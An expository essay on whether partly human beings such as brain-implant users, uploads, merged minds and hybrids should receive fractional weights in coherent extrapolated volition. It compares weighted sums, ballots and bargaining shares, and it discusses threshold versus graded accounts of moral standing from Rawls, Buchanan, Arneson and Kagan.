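# Fractional weights for partly human beings in humanity's extrapolated volition

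## What extrapolated volition is and where a fractional weight would enter

Extrapolated volition is what a person would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more like the person they wished to be. Some writers on artificial intelligence have proposed that a very powerful AI should act on the extrapolated volition of humanity as a whole, instead of on orders or a fixed list of moral rules. The best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as the goal for an AI powerful enough to settle humanity's future. Any such proposal needs a list of the beings whose wishes count. The list is fairly easy to write for people as they are now, but harder once some candidates have brain implants, run on computers or were formed by merging two people. One possible answer is to count such a being as a fraction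 of a human, such as a half or nine tenths.

### From one person's wish to humanity's

Yudkowsky explains volition with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition is box B, because he would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was. Someone who knows this and gives him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him get the diamond.

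The Fred who knows about the diamond is very close to the Fred who asks, so the extrapolation covers only a short distance. Suppose instead that Fred decides to kill Steve and gives a respectable reason, but his real motive is a hatred that he himself thinks wrong and hopes to outgrow. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition. He calls this a medium-distance case because Fred would need a good deal of education and argument before he agreed. At long distance, the present Fred could not make sense of his own volition at all.

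CEV applies this treatment to everyone and then combines the results. In the first step, the AI extrapolates each mind by modeling the person in as much detail as the task requires and working out what they would think after certain changes, such as new knowledge, a year to sit and think, or fifty more years of growing up. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference page on the proposal, sorts the changes into three groups, which are more knowledge, more arguments considered, and better self-knowledge with some gain in self-control. Yudkowsky also wants this step to include how people would influence one another as they grew.

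In the second step, the AI combines the extrapolated volitions, looking for wishes that cohere. A wish coheres more when more people actively agree with it or hold it more strongly, and less when more people actively disagree. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might beat a weak, self-contradictory preference of 60%, in Yudkowsky's example. He also asks for less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity towards one specific future. In Arbital's example, nearly all extrapolated humans might want an AI not to turn them into paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the first and stay out of the second. If nothing coheres, the attempt should fail visibly rather than produce a forced answer.

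Yudkowsky had doubts about these rules of combination before he finished the essay. In a later passage, he removes them from the AI's fixed starting program and treats them as features that humanity might or might not want afterwards. He does this because the program's first job is to determine what should replace it. Anyone who proposes a weight for the second step is therefore amending rules that Yudkowsky left open.

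Nobody yet knows how to carry out either step. Arbital advises against CEV as the target for a first advanced AI, and Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that CEV makes correctness depend on what humanity would want, which requires solving the whole extrapolation problem. The question of weights can be addressed before that problem is solved, because it comes up for any method that combines the idealised wishes of many beings.

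The extrapolation base is the set of beings whose volitions go into the first step. Yudkowsky bases it on "humanity's billions as they exist today" and leaves it to the extrapolated majority to decide whether chimpanzees should join on a later round. Arbital likewise starts from all living humans, with equal weight. The base includes very young children, tribes that have never heard of AI, and any frozen patients whom doctors could revive. It excludes other mammals and the dead. One reason is caution, since extrapolated humans can still choose to include animals if that is right, whereas programmers who include them at the outset may lock in an error. The other reason is political, since the living are the people who could object to the project, and people can agree on "everyone now alive" without haggling.

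Leaving the decision to the extrapolated majority works for chimpanzees because they clearly don't belong on the first list. It works much less well for a woman who was an ordinary member last year but has since had half her cortex replaced, because the programmers must decide whether to include her before there is an extrapolated majority to ask.

### Four kinds of partly human being

A partly human being is any being whose membership in humanity people dispute because of an enhancement, an upload, a merger or the use of human parts in building it. Using the term leaves open whether the being belongs to humanity. The baseline human, used for comparison, is a human without the change in question. Four invented cases show how much the disputes can vary.

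The mildest case is a person with a cognitive implant. An example would be a lawyer who never forgets a document because she has a device in her hippocampus, a brain region that forms new memories. The rest of her brain is unchanged. Real implants do less. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that a man with paralysis used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours and communicated at an average of 56 words a minute. The device decodes attempted speech and cursor movements but does not improve his thinking.

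An upload is a mind that runs on a computer and is copied from a particular human brain. For example, a retired teacher dies, and technicians run a detailed scan of his brain. The upload remembers his pupils and asks after his wife. It has no living cells, but its wishes may be closer to a baseline human's than the lawyer's are.

A merged being is one mind formed from two or more earlier minds. For example, two sisters might link their brains so tightly that after some years only one stream of thought remains, with memories of two childhoods but a single opinion about what to do. Both sisters were plainly human, so the doubt is about how many votes the merged being should get. The sisters had two votes before the merger. Afterwards, someone who counts minds would give the merged being one vote, someone who counts life histories would give it two, and someone who wants a compromise might give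 it 1.5, so a fractional weight can be greater than one.

A hybrid thinks with both biological and artificial parts. For example, an engineer's brain might supply his attachments and fears, while artificial modules that a company trained, rather than copied from anyone, do most of his planning and weigh his options. He differs from the lawyer only in degree, since her memory device also takes part in her thinking. But in the engineer's case it is unclear whose wishes the AI would be extrapolating, and they may partly be the company's.

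Enhancement alone is an awkward reason to reduce anyone's weight in CEV, because extrapolation is itself an imagined enhancement. Yudkowsky explicitly includes more computing power and more neurons in "thought faster", and he accepts that a long enough extrapolation may end in something too powerful and alien for the present person to comprehend. The imagined Fred whom the AI consults could be far more enhanced than the lawyer. A defender of lower weights can reply that the imagined Fred grows out of the real one through changes that follow from Fred's own wishes, whereas the engineer's modules may have brought in outside aims. That reply seems fair for the engineer, but it gives little reason to lower the weight of the lawyer or a faithful upload.

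### A series of small replacements

The case for fractions begins with gradual change. Suppose surgeons replace a woman's brain with artificial parts, a thousandth of it each week for a little over nineteen years, and each part does the work of the tissue it replaces. Before the first operation she is a baseline human, and after the last she has no biological brain tissue. After each operation she still recognises her children and goes back to work. No single operation seems to end her humanity, but if none does, she is as human at the end as at the start. Philosophers call this a sorites argument, from the Greek for a heap, because removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, even though the sand eventually runs out.

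Suppose the programmers are sure that she belongs in the extrapolation base at the start and does not belong there at the end. If membership is all or nothing, they must pick one operation, perhaps the 412th, and take away her whole vote then, even though that operation changes only a thousandth of her brain. If they instead lower her weight by 0.001 at each operation, she loses her vote gradually and has half a vote halfway through the series.

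The series does not prove that the second method is right. Someone can accept the conclusion of the sorites and count her as fully human at the end, reasoning that parts which do the same work give no reason to reduce her weight. Someone else can draw a line, admit that it is arbitrary and defend it as useful, as most people do with the voting age. The sliding scale also involves arbitrary choices. Her weight could decline evenly with the share of tissue replaced, or another designer might keep her at full weight until the surgeons reach the tissue she uses to judge right and wrong. The series also does not cover every kind of partly human being. The upload made from a single scan reaches much the same end point in one step, and the merged sisters did not come about through gradual replacement.

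A supporter of fractions might argue that two people who are almost exactly alike should not differ by a whole vote. On this view, a being halfway along the series has some claim to a say in humanity's future, so a weight of zero wrongs it. But if the claim is only partial, a full vote dilutes the say of people whose claim nobody doubts. The supporter could add that a fraction gives each camp something, where otherwise one camp must lose outright, and that Yudkowsky wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's starting program.

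The peacemaking argument is weaker than the argument about near-identical neighbours. Arbital favours "the people who are still alive" as a boundary largely because it is simple, and a weight of 0.5 is less simple. People who disagreed over zero and one could go on to disagree over 0.3 and 0.7. The argument about near-identical neighbours supports a weight without sudden drops, but it does not determine what any individual's weight should be.

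### The weighted sum, and what half a vote could mean

The simplest way to write a weight into the second step is a weighted sum:

F(x) = w1·u1(x) + w2·u2(x) + ...

Here x is an outcome that the AI could bring about. The term u1(x) measures how strongly the first being's extrapolated volition favours x, which economists would call its utility, and w1 is that being's weight. The second being has u2(x) and w2, and the dots stand for the matching terms for every other member of the extrapolation base. F(x) is the total, and the AI chooses the outcome with the highest total. A baseline human has a weight of 1. A weight of 0 removes a being's wishes from the sum, and a partly human being might have any weight in between. The weight affects only the sum, so the AI extrapolates a half-weight being's volition as carefully as anyone else's and then multiplies the resulting utility by one half.

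Neither Yudkowsky nor Arbital writes CEV as a sum. The formula makes the effect of a weight easy to see, but it leaves out a good deal, including that objections are meant to block an outcome more easily than support can bring one about. The example below uses invented numbers. The base has three members, two baseline humans called Ana and Ben and one hybrid, and the AI must choose between outcomes A and B.

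| Being | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 2 |
| Ben | 5 | 4 |
| Hybrid | 1 | 8 |

If the hybrid has a weight of 1, A totals 12 and B totals 14, so the AI chooses B. If the hybrid has a weight of 0.5, A totals 11.5 and B totals 10, so the AI chooses A. The AI's choice changes at a weight of about 0.71.

"Half a vote" could mean halving the hybrid's utilities in this way. That makes sense only if everyone's utilities are on a common scale, since otherwise a change of units could double the hybrid's numbers and cancel the halving. But "vote" also suggests ballots, and Arbital uses "extrapolated vote", "voting strength" and "negotiating strength" without distinguishing them, although they can differ.

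If half a vote means half as many ballots, Ana and Ben get two each and the hybrid gets one. Each being casts all its ballots for the outcome it prefers, so A wins four to one. If the hybrid also had two ballots, A would still win, four to two, even though the weighted sum favours B when all three weights are equal. Ballots record which outcome a being prefers but not how strongly, so they are a poor fit for CEV, in which a minority that cares a lot can outweigh a majority that cares little.

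Half a vote could also mean half the usual bargaining strength. Arbital cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, a way of handling uncertainty between moral theories in which each theory's delegates can use much of their limited influence on the decision that matters most to them. Applied to beings, the model lets them trade support across many decisions. Ana and Ben would have two shares each and the hybrid one. Ben barely prefers A, so the hybrid can offer to back him on another decision in return for his support for B. If he accepts, they hold three of the five shares and B wins. The hybrid loses under the other two readings, although its nominal weight is still half.

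The value of a bargaining share also depends on what happens if the parties reach no deal. In Bostrom's original version, as Arbital describes it, negotiation starts from a lottery in which each participant has some chance of becoming dictator, so half a share would presumably mean half the usual chance. Thomas Cederborg pointed out a serious fault in this arrangement, which Arbital has acknowledged since 2023. If 1% of participants sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is a hundred times as bad as the best future is good, the others will concede almost anything to escape a 1% risk of it. Under those conditions, a being with a very small share could still control most of the future.

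## What the proposals for extrapolated volition say about unequal weights

Someone has to decide that a being gets half a vote, whether that means half the utility, half the ballots or half a bargaining share. For living humans, Yudkowsky and Arbital start from equal weights. Other writers would give more weight to contributors or to the powerful, restrict the extrapolation base to a few distinguished people, or open it to every sentient being. None of them sets a fraction for a hybrid, an upload or a merged being. Yudkowsky and Arbital propose starting with a simple base and letting its extrapolated volition decide whom to add. That is good advice only if the decision doesn't depend on who had a vote at the start.

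### Unequal wishes but equal people

Under Yudkowsky's original rules, a wish can lose influence for reasons besides having few supporters. He calls a volition muddled when it contradicts itself, as when a man would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. A volition has spread when the AI can't predict it with confidence, for example because the man has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Opposition counts for less when it is muddled, and support counts for more when it rests on a settled philosophy. Muddle, spread and distance all reduce a wish's influence faster when the wish is to make something happen than when it is to prevent something.

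A partly human being could gain or lose influence under these rules without having a special weight. If the engineer's biological attachments conflict with the plans of his artificial modules, his volition may be muddled and his opposition would count for less. The lawyer who never forgets a document might hold more settled views than her neighbours and count for more. But these adjustments apply separately to each question. The engineer could be torn about whether to leave Earth but certain that nobody should switch off his modules, and only his wish about leaving would count for less. The same would be true of a baseline human with the same inner conflict. A weight of 0.5 is much less precise, since it would halve the engineer's influence on both questions.

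Yudkowsky opposes weighting volitions according to whose they are. When Samantha Atkins asked whether a rare individual's vision might make a better goal than the collective's, he answered that he strongly disliked the idea of weighting volitions by wisdom and kindness, because it "smacks of disenfranchisement". He also asked who would judge those qualities. He considers people who think themselves wise poor candidates, and says that programmers who write their own standard of wisdom into the AI are "taking over the world by proxy". He adds that if even the best people are not good enough as they are, the AI will have to extrapolate them further, and then it might as well extrapolate everyone. He gives the programmers no larger vote than anyone else.

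The process could still produce unequal weights. Extrapolated humanity might decide to weight volitions by wisdom, but a majority of volitions would first have to agree on how to judge wisdom.

Yudkowsky's worry about proxies applies to scores of how human someone is as well as to scores of how wise they are. A programmer who deducts a tenth of a vote for an artificial memory writes into the AI a personal view of what makes someone human. So does a programmer who gives the lawyer a full vote or none. Yudkowsky admits as much about his own proposal when he writes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". His objection is a reason for modesty about every starting weight, not just fractional ones.

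### The political argument for equality

Arbital defends equal weights mainly on the grounds that people with different values could agree on them in advance. It gives the analogy of two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron by a factor of a million. Neither would let the other program his figure into an AI, and both would be unhappy with a figure in between, but they could agree to have the AI work out the mass from the evidence. Similarly, Alice and Bob may expect their extrapolated volitions to clash. Alice cannot persuade a third person, Carol, that the AI should follow Alice alone unless Carol expects Alice's volition to be closer to her own than Bob's is. Extrapolating everyone is the obvious option for them to agree on. Game theorists call this a Schelling point, a solution that people would pick without talking to each other.

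The example of the physicists is a problem for anyone who offers fractions as a compromise. Both physicists reject the middle figure. In the same way, people who think the engineer is fully human and people who think he has left humanity might both regard a weight of 0.5 as a mistake. The two groups might find it easier to agree on how to settle the question.

Arbital uses the same political argument to keep animals off the first list. Animals get no vote because they do not sponsor the project, could not stop it, and will not get angry at people who seem to be taking over the world. Someone who wants animals protected has to use some of their own influence to get it, which Arbital considers fair to people who don't care about animals. It also expects this to take little influence. Few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence exists, so a small group that strongly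 objects should be able to prevent the harm.

Most partly human beings differ from animals in these respects. The lawyer can donate to the project, campaign against it or take it to court. So can the engineer and the merged sisters, although the argument doesn't establish whether the sisters are one living person or two. If people are included in the base because they can support or resist the project, the lawyer and the engineer have the same claim to a place as their neighbours, and the argument gives no reason to reduce their weight to a fraction.

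The retired teacher's upload is a harder case, because people would disagree about whether he is "still alive". Arbital leaves out the dead partly because they cannot complain, but the upload can. It counts powerless people, such as young children, partly because they will be present in the future that the AI shapes and partly because their relatives might take offence at their exclusion. The upload will be present too, and his wife might well take offence if he were excluded, so these reasons favour including him.

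A commenter in the discussion below Arbital's article doubts that equality is the obvious rule for people to agree on. In the commenter's example, Alice wants equal weight for everyone now living, and Bob wants it for every creature whose volition an AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, prefers weights based on current influence. Dennis, who is old-fashioned, would count all humans who have ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, would count people who would have existed in future generations. The commenter thinks that none of these rules is so natural that people who prefer the others would accept it.

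The commenter's stronger point is that equal weights may fail to prevent a fight over AI, if that is their aim. The natural rule for that aim would give each person enough influence to remove their reason to fight. Equal weights would instead take a great deal of influence away from researchers, investors and regulators, who are best placed to wreck the agreement. The commenter accepts that an advanced AI will create enough wealth that people who want happy, normal lives don't need to fight. But people who care about what happens in the world as a whole will still compete, because satisfying any of their preferences uses resources.

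This seems right as a prediction about bargaining, since governments and AI companies are unlikely to begin a negotiation by giving up their advantages. A defender of equality can still point out that outsiders could check a rule of one vote per living person fairly easily, whereas everyone would be tempted to reopen a negotiated table of weights. The same reasoning counts against setting a separate fraction for each kind of implant, but not against including people with implants, since a rule that ignores implants is simpler than one that measures them.

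### Weights for contribution, power and distinction

Arbital departs from equal weights in one place. It considers that 90% of humanity, even after extrapolation, might accept a world in which they had rights but could create artificial people and hurt them. The people who built the AI would then have helped to produce something they consider monstrous. To guard against this, Arbital suggests that the AI first extrapolate everyone with equal weight, then separately extrapolate the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contribution. Contribution could mean what someone achieved, what they could reasonably have expected to achieve, or how much they did of what was in their power.

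The contributors' volition may only approve or reject the result, because the check is meant to catch results that are too horrible to allow. For the same reason, the AI removes any thoughts of rejecting the result to get a better deal. The plan is therefore made with equal weights, and the unequal weights apply only to the veto. An engineer who had done most of the work would hold most of the weight in this check, however little of his thinking was biological.

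If the contributors reject the plan, the AI starts again from all living humans but drops the "weighted portions" of their decision processes that would act alone and without concern for others if they had unchecked power. The contributors then vote on the new result. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down safely or the project follows a fallback agreed in advance.

Dropping portions comes close to counting a person in part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI gives Alice a 70% chance of becoming someone who cares about others and a 30% chance of becoming a tyrant. On one reading, the fallback keeps the caring 70% and discards the rest. Arbital doesn't specify whether Alice would then have a full vote or 0.7 of one. The procedure could help in the engineer's case, because it might remove a ruthless aim that the company built into his modules while leaving his own wishes alone.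 But what it discards depends on how someone would treat others, so it could discard more of a selfish baseline human than of a kind hybrid.

Roko, who wrote about CEV on the forum LessWrong, listed the problems that anyone building it would have to solve. One was that major governments might get involved, and somebody would then have to get them to agree, without starting a nuclear war, on how far to skew the result towards volitions weighted by geopolitical power. Roko was warning about what governments would demand and offered no formula. Any such formula would assign unequal weights based on who could cause trouble, regardless of who was human, so a president with a brain implant might count for more than a million unenhanced villagers.

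*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, an online essay, proposes extrapolating only a small group, such as Nobel Prize winners, and giving everyone else no weight. The writer argues that scanning a few brains would be easier than scanning seven billion, and that a fairly uniform group would produce less muddle and spread. The writer also trusts the laureates' character more than humanity's and considers disenfranchisement a minor harm next to the joy and suffering at stake. One commenter replied that laureates stand out mainly for their intelligence, which extrapolation already gives everyone. Others thought the Pope and the Dalai Lama would be more obvious choices but not good ones, which shows that a group can be easy to agree on for reasons other than merit.

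The essay uses no fractional weights, since a person is either in the group or out of it. The writer thinks that what the average living human would like should be weighed against the desires of uploads created later, but doesn't say how much one should count relative to the other.

### Sentience in place of humanity

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret objects to using humanity as the test for whose volition is extrapolated. His proposal, Sentientist CEV, would extrapolate the volition of every being with a non-negligible chance of sentience, by which he means the capacity for good or bad experiences. This would include animals and possible digital minds as well as humans.

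Moret compares a base of only humans to a base of only the chief executive of the laboratory that builds the AI, and to a base of only men, both of which almost everyone would reject. The executive might, after enough thought, care about everyone equally, but we would still refuse to rely on that, because everyone else would suffer if he didn't. Moret thinks a human base puts animals and digital minds in the same position, and probably a worse one, since people tend to care less about beings unlike themselves, and he cites factory farming as evidence. He answers Arbital's point that a human base is simpler by noting that a base of one person would be simpler still.

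The engineer and the lawyer would qualify for this base because they are as clearly sentient as anyone. The upload would need only a non-negligible chance of sentience. Future beings would join once they existed, so that the AI could not create many easily satisfied digital minds and serve them instead of everyone else. Those already in the base would decide, through their volitions, which new minds to create, knowing that those minds would get a say.

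The published paper doesn't work out how much each being should count. In a passage he cut before publication, Moret proposed multiplying the strength of a being's interests by the credence that it is sentient and therefore has morally relevant interests. This is a fractional weight, but it reflects doubt about whether the being has such interests at all. It would hardly affect the engineer, but it could lower the upload's weight because more people would question his sentience. This could happen even if the upload's wants were closer than the engineer's to those of a baseline human.

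Moret also does not go so far as to recommend adopting his proposal. An AI that cared about digital minds might create huge numbers of them and then fail to notice that they were suffering. An error that reversed the AI's goal could be even worse. People who want only humans in the extrapolation base might also react so strongly against a wider one that animals and digital minds ended up worse off. He considers the moral reasons for Sentientist CEV very strong but leaves open whether these dangers outweigh them.

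Later online debate has not produced a proposal to weight beings by how human they are. One participant suggested that the AI might weight animals by their sentience, which again is a different measure. Giving partly human beings a fraction of a vote would therefore be an addition to the proposals, and anyone who wants to add it has to argue for it.

### Letting the first round decide

Under the proposals from Yudkowsky and Arbital, programmers would avoid supplying such an argument at the start. To apply the approach to hybrids, they would begin with the simplest base that people could accept, such as one vote for each baseline human. The AI would extrapolate those humans' volitions and work out what rule they would choose next. If they would give hybrids a full vote, or 0.8 of one, the AI would use that rule from then on.

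There are good reasons to let the extrapolated humans choose the fraction. They would know more than the programmers about what it is like to be a hybrid and would have spent longer on puzzles such as the series of small replacements. If the programmers chose it, they would be guessing, and their guess might last forever. Yudkowsky gives a similar reason for starting with one collective process instead of a separate AI for each person. A collective can vote to divide itself, but separate processes would have no way to rewrite the rules between them.

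Moret replies that designers cannot leave the choice of base to the AI, because the AI needs a base before it can work anything out. He draws on Baum, who says designers must choose whose views to include, how to identify them, and how to combine them. A defender of deferral can accept this and call the programmers' choice provisional, but it is provisional only if someone would later change it, and the hybrids outside the base have no vote on that.

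An illustration with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. There are 100 baseline humans and 20 hybrids. After extrapolation, 45 of the baseline humans favour full votes for hybrids and 55 oppose them, while all 20 hybrids are in favour. If each hybrid starts with a weight of w, the votes in favour come to 45 + 20w out of a total of 100 + 20w. A majority requires

45 + 20w > 50 + 10w

and this holds only if w is greater than 0.5. The starting weight decides the answer. The table shows the share in favour for this case and for two cases in which the baseline humans are less evenly divided.

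| Starting weight of each hybrid | 45 of 100 baseline humans in favour | 80 in favour | 20 in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0% | 80.0% | 20.0% |
| 0.25 | 47.6% | 81.0% | 23.8% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 81.8% | 27.3% |
| 0.75 | 52.2% | 82.6% | 30.4% |
| 1 | 54.2% | 83.3% | 33.3% |

Further rounds don't help in the divided case if nobody changes their mind. Hybrids who start with full votes help to elect a rule that gives them full votes, which the next round confirms, while hybrids who start with no votes lose every round. Yudkowsky foresaw that different starting definitions might settle into different stable results, and he was content with that as long as each one was a nice place to live. Baseline humans might find a future in which hybrids have no say very nice, but the hybrids would probably disagree.

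If all 20 hybrids favour inclusion, the starting weight matters only if between 41 and 50 of the 100 baseline humans also favour it. With 51 or more, inclusion wins even if the hybrids have no votes, and with 40 or fewer it cannot win a majority even if they have full votes. The range shrinks if hybrids disagree. If only 15 of the 20 wanted full votes in the original case, inclusion would only tie at a weight of 1.

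More hybrids would widen the range. With 200 hybrids, all in favour, and the same 45 baseline supporters, any starting weight above 0.05 would be enough for inclusion to pass. Deferral is therefore safest while hybrids are rare. Requiring a larger majority would not solve the problem either. Under a two-thirds rule, inclusion would fail at any starting weight with 45 baseline supporters, but the starting weight would decide the outcome with 60 to 66.

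The example also treats CEV as a headcount, but CEV takes account of how strongly people care. If the 45 baseline supporters cared twice as much as the 55 opponents, they would outweigh the opponents by 90 to 55, even without the hybrids. According to Arbital, this is how a minority would protect animals. The opponents could equally prevail if they cared more, perhaps because they feared losing control of their future.

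The best reply for deferral is that extrapolated humans may not be closely divided. Yudkowsky thinks many disagreements come from mistakes of fact, poor reasoning, or impulses that people would rather not have. Knowledge and reflection should reduce all three. He adds that hatreds tend to cancel out, since each side of a conflict hates the other, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. If opposition to hybrids comes mostly from ignorance or disgust, 45 supporters might become 80, and inclusion would win at every starting weight in the table.

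*Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, an online post, extends this optimism to a harsh ruler. It argues that he probably does not enjoy lying, faking elections or disposing of disloyal generals, and does these things to stay in power. He probably does enjoy admiration, but his admirers need not suffer to provide it. If that is right, a good deal of cruelty would disappear from people's extrapolated wishes once it no longer served a purpose. However, a baseline human's opposition to votes for hybrids might survive reflection, because each added vote dilutes the others, and someone who understood this perfectly could still prefer not to share the vote.

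Wide agreement doesn't have to favour the hybrids either. Arbital raises the concern that a 90% majority could agree on mistreating artificial people, and Yudkowsky accepts that a large majority might vote to remove everyone else from the base. With only 20 baseline supporters in the example, the answer is no at every starting weight up to 1. Agreement has the advantage of making the result independent of the starting weight, but it doesn't make the result fair.

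Deferral also doesn't easily explain why the first round should include all baseline humans. The proposal to begin with Nobel laureates uses the same idea, on the expectation that their volition might later open the process to everyone. Arbital acknowledges this difficulty. Two of its reasons for leaving out animals, that including them might be a mistake and that their extrapolated wishes might be horrible, would equally justify a base of only the project's contributors. The political argument, that other people are here and can object, rules that out. But the lawyer and the engineer are also here and can object, so someone who uses that argument to include all baseline humans has little ground for making those two wait a round.

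The programmers could test whether the starting weight matters by having the AI work out the first round twice, once with hybrids at 0 and once with hybrids at 1. Yudkowsky would let them try a small number of plausible definitions of what humanity wants, provided that they only check whether the results agree and do not pick the one they like. In a simple vote like the one above, the share in favour moves in only one direction as the weight rises, so if both runs give the same answer, every weight in between does too. If the runs disagree, Yudkowsky's rule against forcing an answer suggests that humanity has no coherent wish about hybrids yet, and the programmers still have to choose a weight.

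## Equal standing above a threshold or standing by degree

Whoever chooses the weight could reject fractions altogether. On one well-known view, everyone who has certain mental capacities to a sufficient degree has equal standing. Applied to the extrapolation base, this view would give every being above the threshold a weight of 1. On the rival view, standing rises with these capacities. This allows weights other than 1, but it gives little support to people who want half a vote for a hybrid, because an enhanced being would often rank above a baseline human.

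### The range property

The political philosopher John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, explains equality with an example from geometry. Points inside a circle lie at different distances from the centre, but all of them are equally inside it. Rawls calls being inside the circle a range property. A thing has such a property if its measurements fall within a certain range, and everything that has the property has it equally.

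Rawls's range property for people is moral personality. It requires the capacity to form a view of one's own good, expressed in a plan of life, and the capacity for a sense of justice, which is a normally effective desire to apply and act on principles of justice. A person needs only a minimum of each. Someone with an outstanding sense of justice may make a better judge than her neighbours, but she has the same basic liberties. Infants qualify too, because Rawls requires only the capacities, not their exercise. He leaves open whether beings without moral personality could also have a claim to equal justice.

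Rawls's idea was meant for human societies, but it is easy to apply to partly human beings. The lawyer with the memory device, the retired teacher's upload and the engineer with artificial modules can all plan a life and, as far as the examples show, act on principles of justice, so each would get a weight of 1. The woman whose brain tissue is replaced in small steps would also get 1 at every stage, because the replacements don't reduce what she can do. The merged sisters would get 1, not 1.5, if they are now one person, but the range property doesn't determine whether they are.

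Allen Buchanan applied a threshold to enhanced humans in *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009). Some philosophers had worried that people with greatly enhanced minds would have a higher moral status than ordinary persons, who might then lose some of their protection against harm. Buchanan bases the threshold on the capacity for mutual accountability, which means giving reasons and heeding the reasons of others. Enhancement could make someone much better at this, but she would still be a person like everyone else, because there is no higher status to reach. His threshold would therefore keep the lawyer's weight from rising above 1 or falling below it. In *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status* (2013), Douglas argues that Buchanan's response fails. Others add that ordinary humans may be unable to describe a higher status even if one exists, much as a dog could not describe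 accountability.

### Why differences above the line might matter

The main objection to equal standing above a threshold comes from Arneson's *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?* (1999). Suppose that height determined moral status and that everyone over six feet tall was a first-class citizen. A seven-foot woman could ask why her extra foot doesn't raise her status further. Likewise, if having enough rational capacity gives a being higher status than all other animals, it is odd that having more makes no difference. Floris (2023), in *Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality*, calls this the variations objection.

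Arneson accepts that the threshold could be a wide band, with "near-persons" in the middle. But widening the band doesn't explain why differences above the band should not count. A saintly genius may be as far above someone who only just qualifies as that person is above a near-person. Arneson asks what mistake someone would be making by treating the two gaps as equally important.

He also considers capacities that don't seem to come in degrees, such as the ability to set a goal at all. He imagines a creature that sets a goal only three times in its life, once a decade, and each time the goal is to have lunch now. The creature has the ability, but few people would call it a person. Personhood seems to depend on setting sensible goals at a reasonable pace after weighing complex considerations, and some people do this better than others.

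Rawls replies to part of this by arguing that people expect unequal rights because they assume that rights exist to maximise something, such as total satisfaction. Only someone with that aim has a reason to look for differences in ability. CEV can still use equal weights, even though its weighted sum is a maximising rule, because the AI maximises only after someone has set the weights. A designer who believes in equality could set them all at 1. Rawls's reply shows that graded standing doesn't follow automatically from unequal capacities, but he says less about why standing should be equal.

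Andersson, in *Distributive justice, social cooperation, and the basis of equality* (2022), tries to explain why people who have a sufficient sense of justice have equal standing, even if some have more of it than others. He limits the argument to distributive justice, meaning fair terms among people who cooperate under shared rules. A sense of justice matters there because nobody can take part without one. Just as a racing driver has no greater right to the road than anyone else who passed the driving test, having more than the required sense of justice doesn't give a person higher standing.

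Andersson recognises that people who meet the requirement could still differ in status, and that those with higher status would then deserve a greater say in choosing the rules. He therefore adds that nobody deserves their genes or upbringing, and that it seems implausible for undeserved advantages to give someone a stronger claim to decide how others live. He considers this good but not conclusive evidence for equality.

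The argument is somewhat weaker for enhancements, because the lawyer may have saved for years to buy her memory device, which makes her advantage harder to call undeserved. Still, it would be hard to justify to people who could not afford the operation that she could buy a larger vote. The argument also counts against giving her a smaller vote. If surgeons implanted the device after an accident, it would be just as strange for her bad luck to reduce her vote.

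Arneson discusses a more practical defence of equality, that treating everyone equally is safer because people judge each other's rationality badly and with prejudice. This is a good reason to distrust a government that grades its citizens, but it is much weaker for CEV, because an AI that could extrapolate a person's volition could probably measure her reasoning too. Christiano (2014) sees a choice between accepting some differences in status and treating differences above the threshold like natural talents, which call for redistribution but don't affect rank. He leans towards the latter but finds neither fully satisfactory.

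Even if differences above the threshold don't count, someone has to decide where to set it. Rawls admits that moral personality is vague and warns against taking vagueness as an argument for graded rights. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* objects that the problem is arbitrariness as well as vagueness. A threshold is vague if some cases near it have no definite answer, and arbitrary if nobody has a good enough reason to set it at one level rather than slightly higher or lower. Treating doubtful cases generously may deal with vagueness, but the limits of the doubtful range are just as arbitrary.

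The paper's solution is to keep the threshold but make the jump in status smaller. In its example, the threshold lies at 5 units of some capacity. A conventional theory might give a being with 4 units a status of 4 and a being with 6 units a status of 10. The paper argues that their statuses should be much closer, with large differences only between beings far from the threshold.

This leaves some room for fractions in CEV, but only below the threshold. Suppose that a scanning error damages an upload, so that it can still plan its life but has slightly too little sense of justice to qualify. The paper's reasoning would support a weight not far below 1, such as 0.8, whereas a strict threshold might give it nothing. The reasoning would not support lowering the engineer's weight, since he is well above the threshold. Many people would not want to accept that the same reasoning also raises the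 status of dolphins and great apes near the threshold. The paper accepts this and argues that persons cannot both be equal to one another and have a status far above that of those animals.

### Kagan's hierarchy of mental capacities

Shelly Kagan makes the best-known recent case for standing by degree in *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019). He objects to a threshold wherever it is placed, because "the very idea of this sort of sharp cutoff point seems arbitrary and unjustified" (quoted in *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*). He thinks any being with any autonomy has some standing, and that more autonomy brings stronger rights. Autonomy in his sense involves having preferences, choosing among them and setting ends.

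Part of Kagan's case is about fairness. Many people believe that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. A mouse's life contains far less good than almost any human's, so if mice and humans had equal status, humans would owe mice an enormous transfer of resources. Kagan finds this unbelievable and concludes that mice have a lower status. The example is persuasive about mice, but it gives much less reason to rank one person above another. Arneson also finds priority for the worse off implausible between persons and nonpersons, but plausible among persons.

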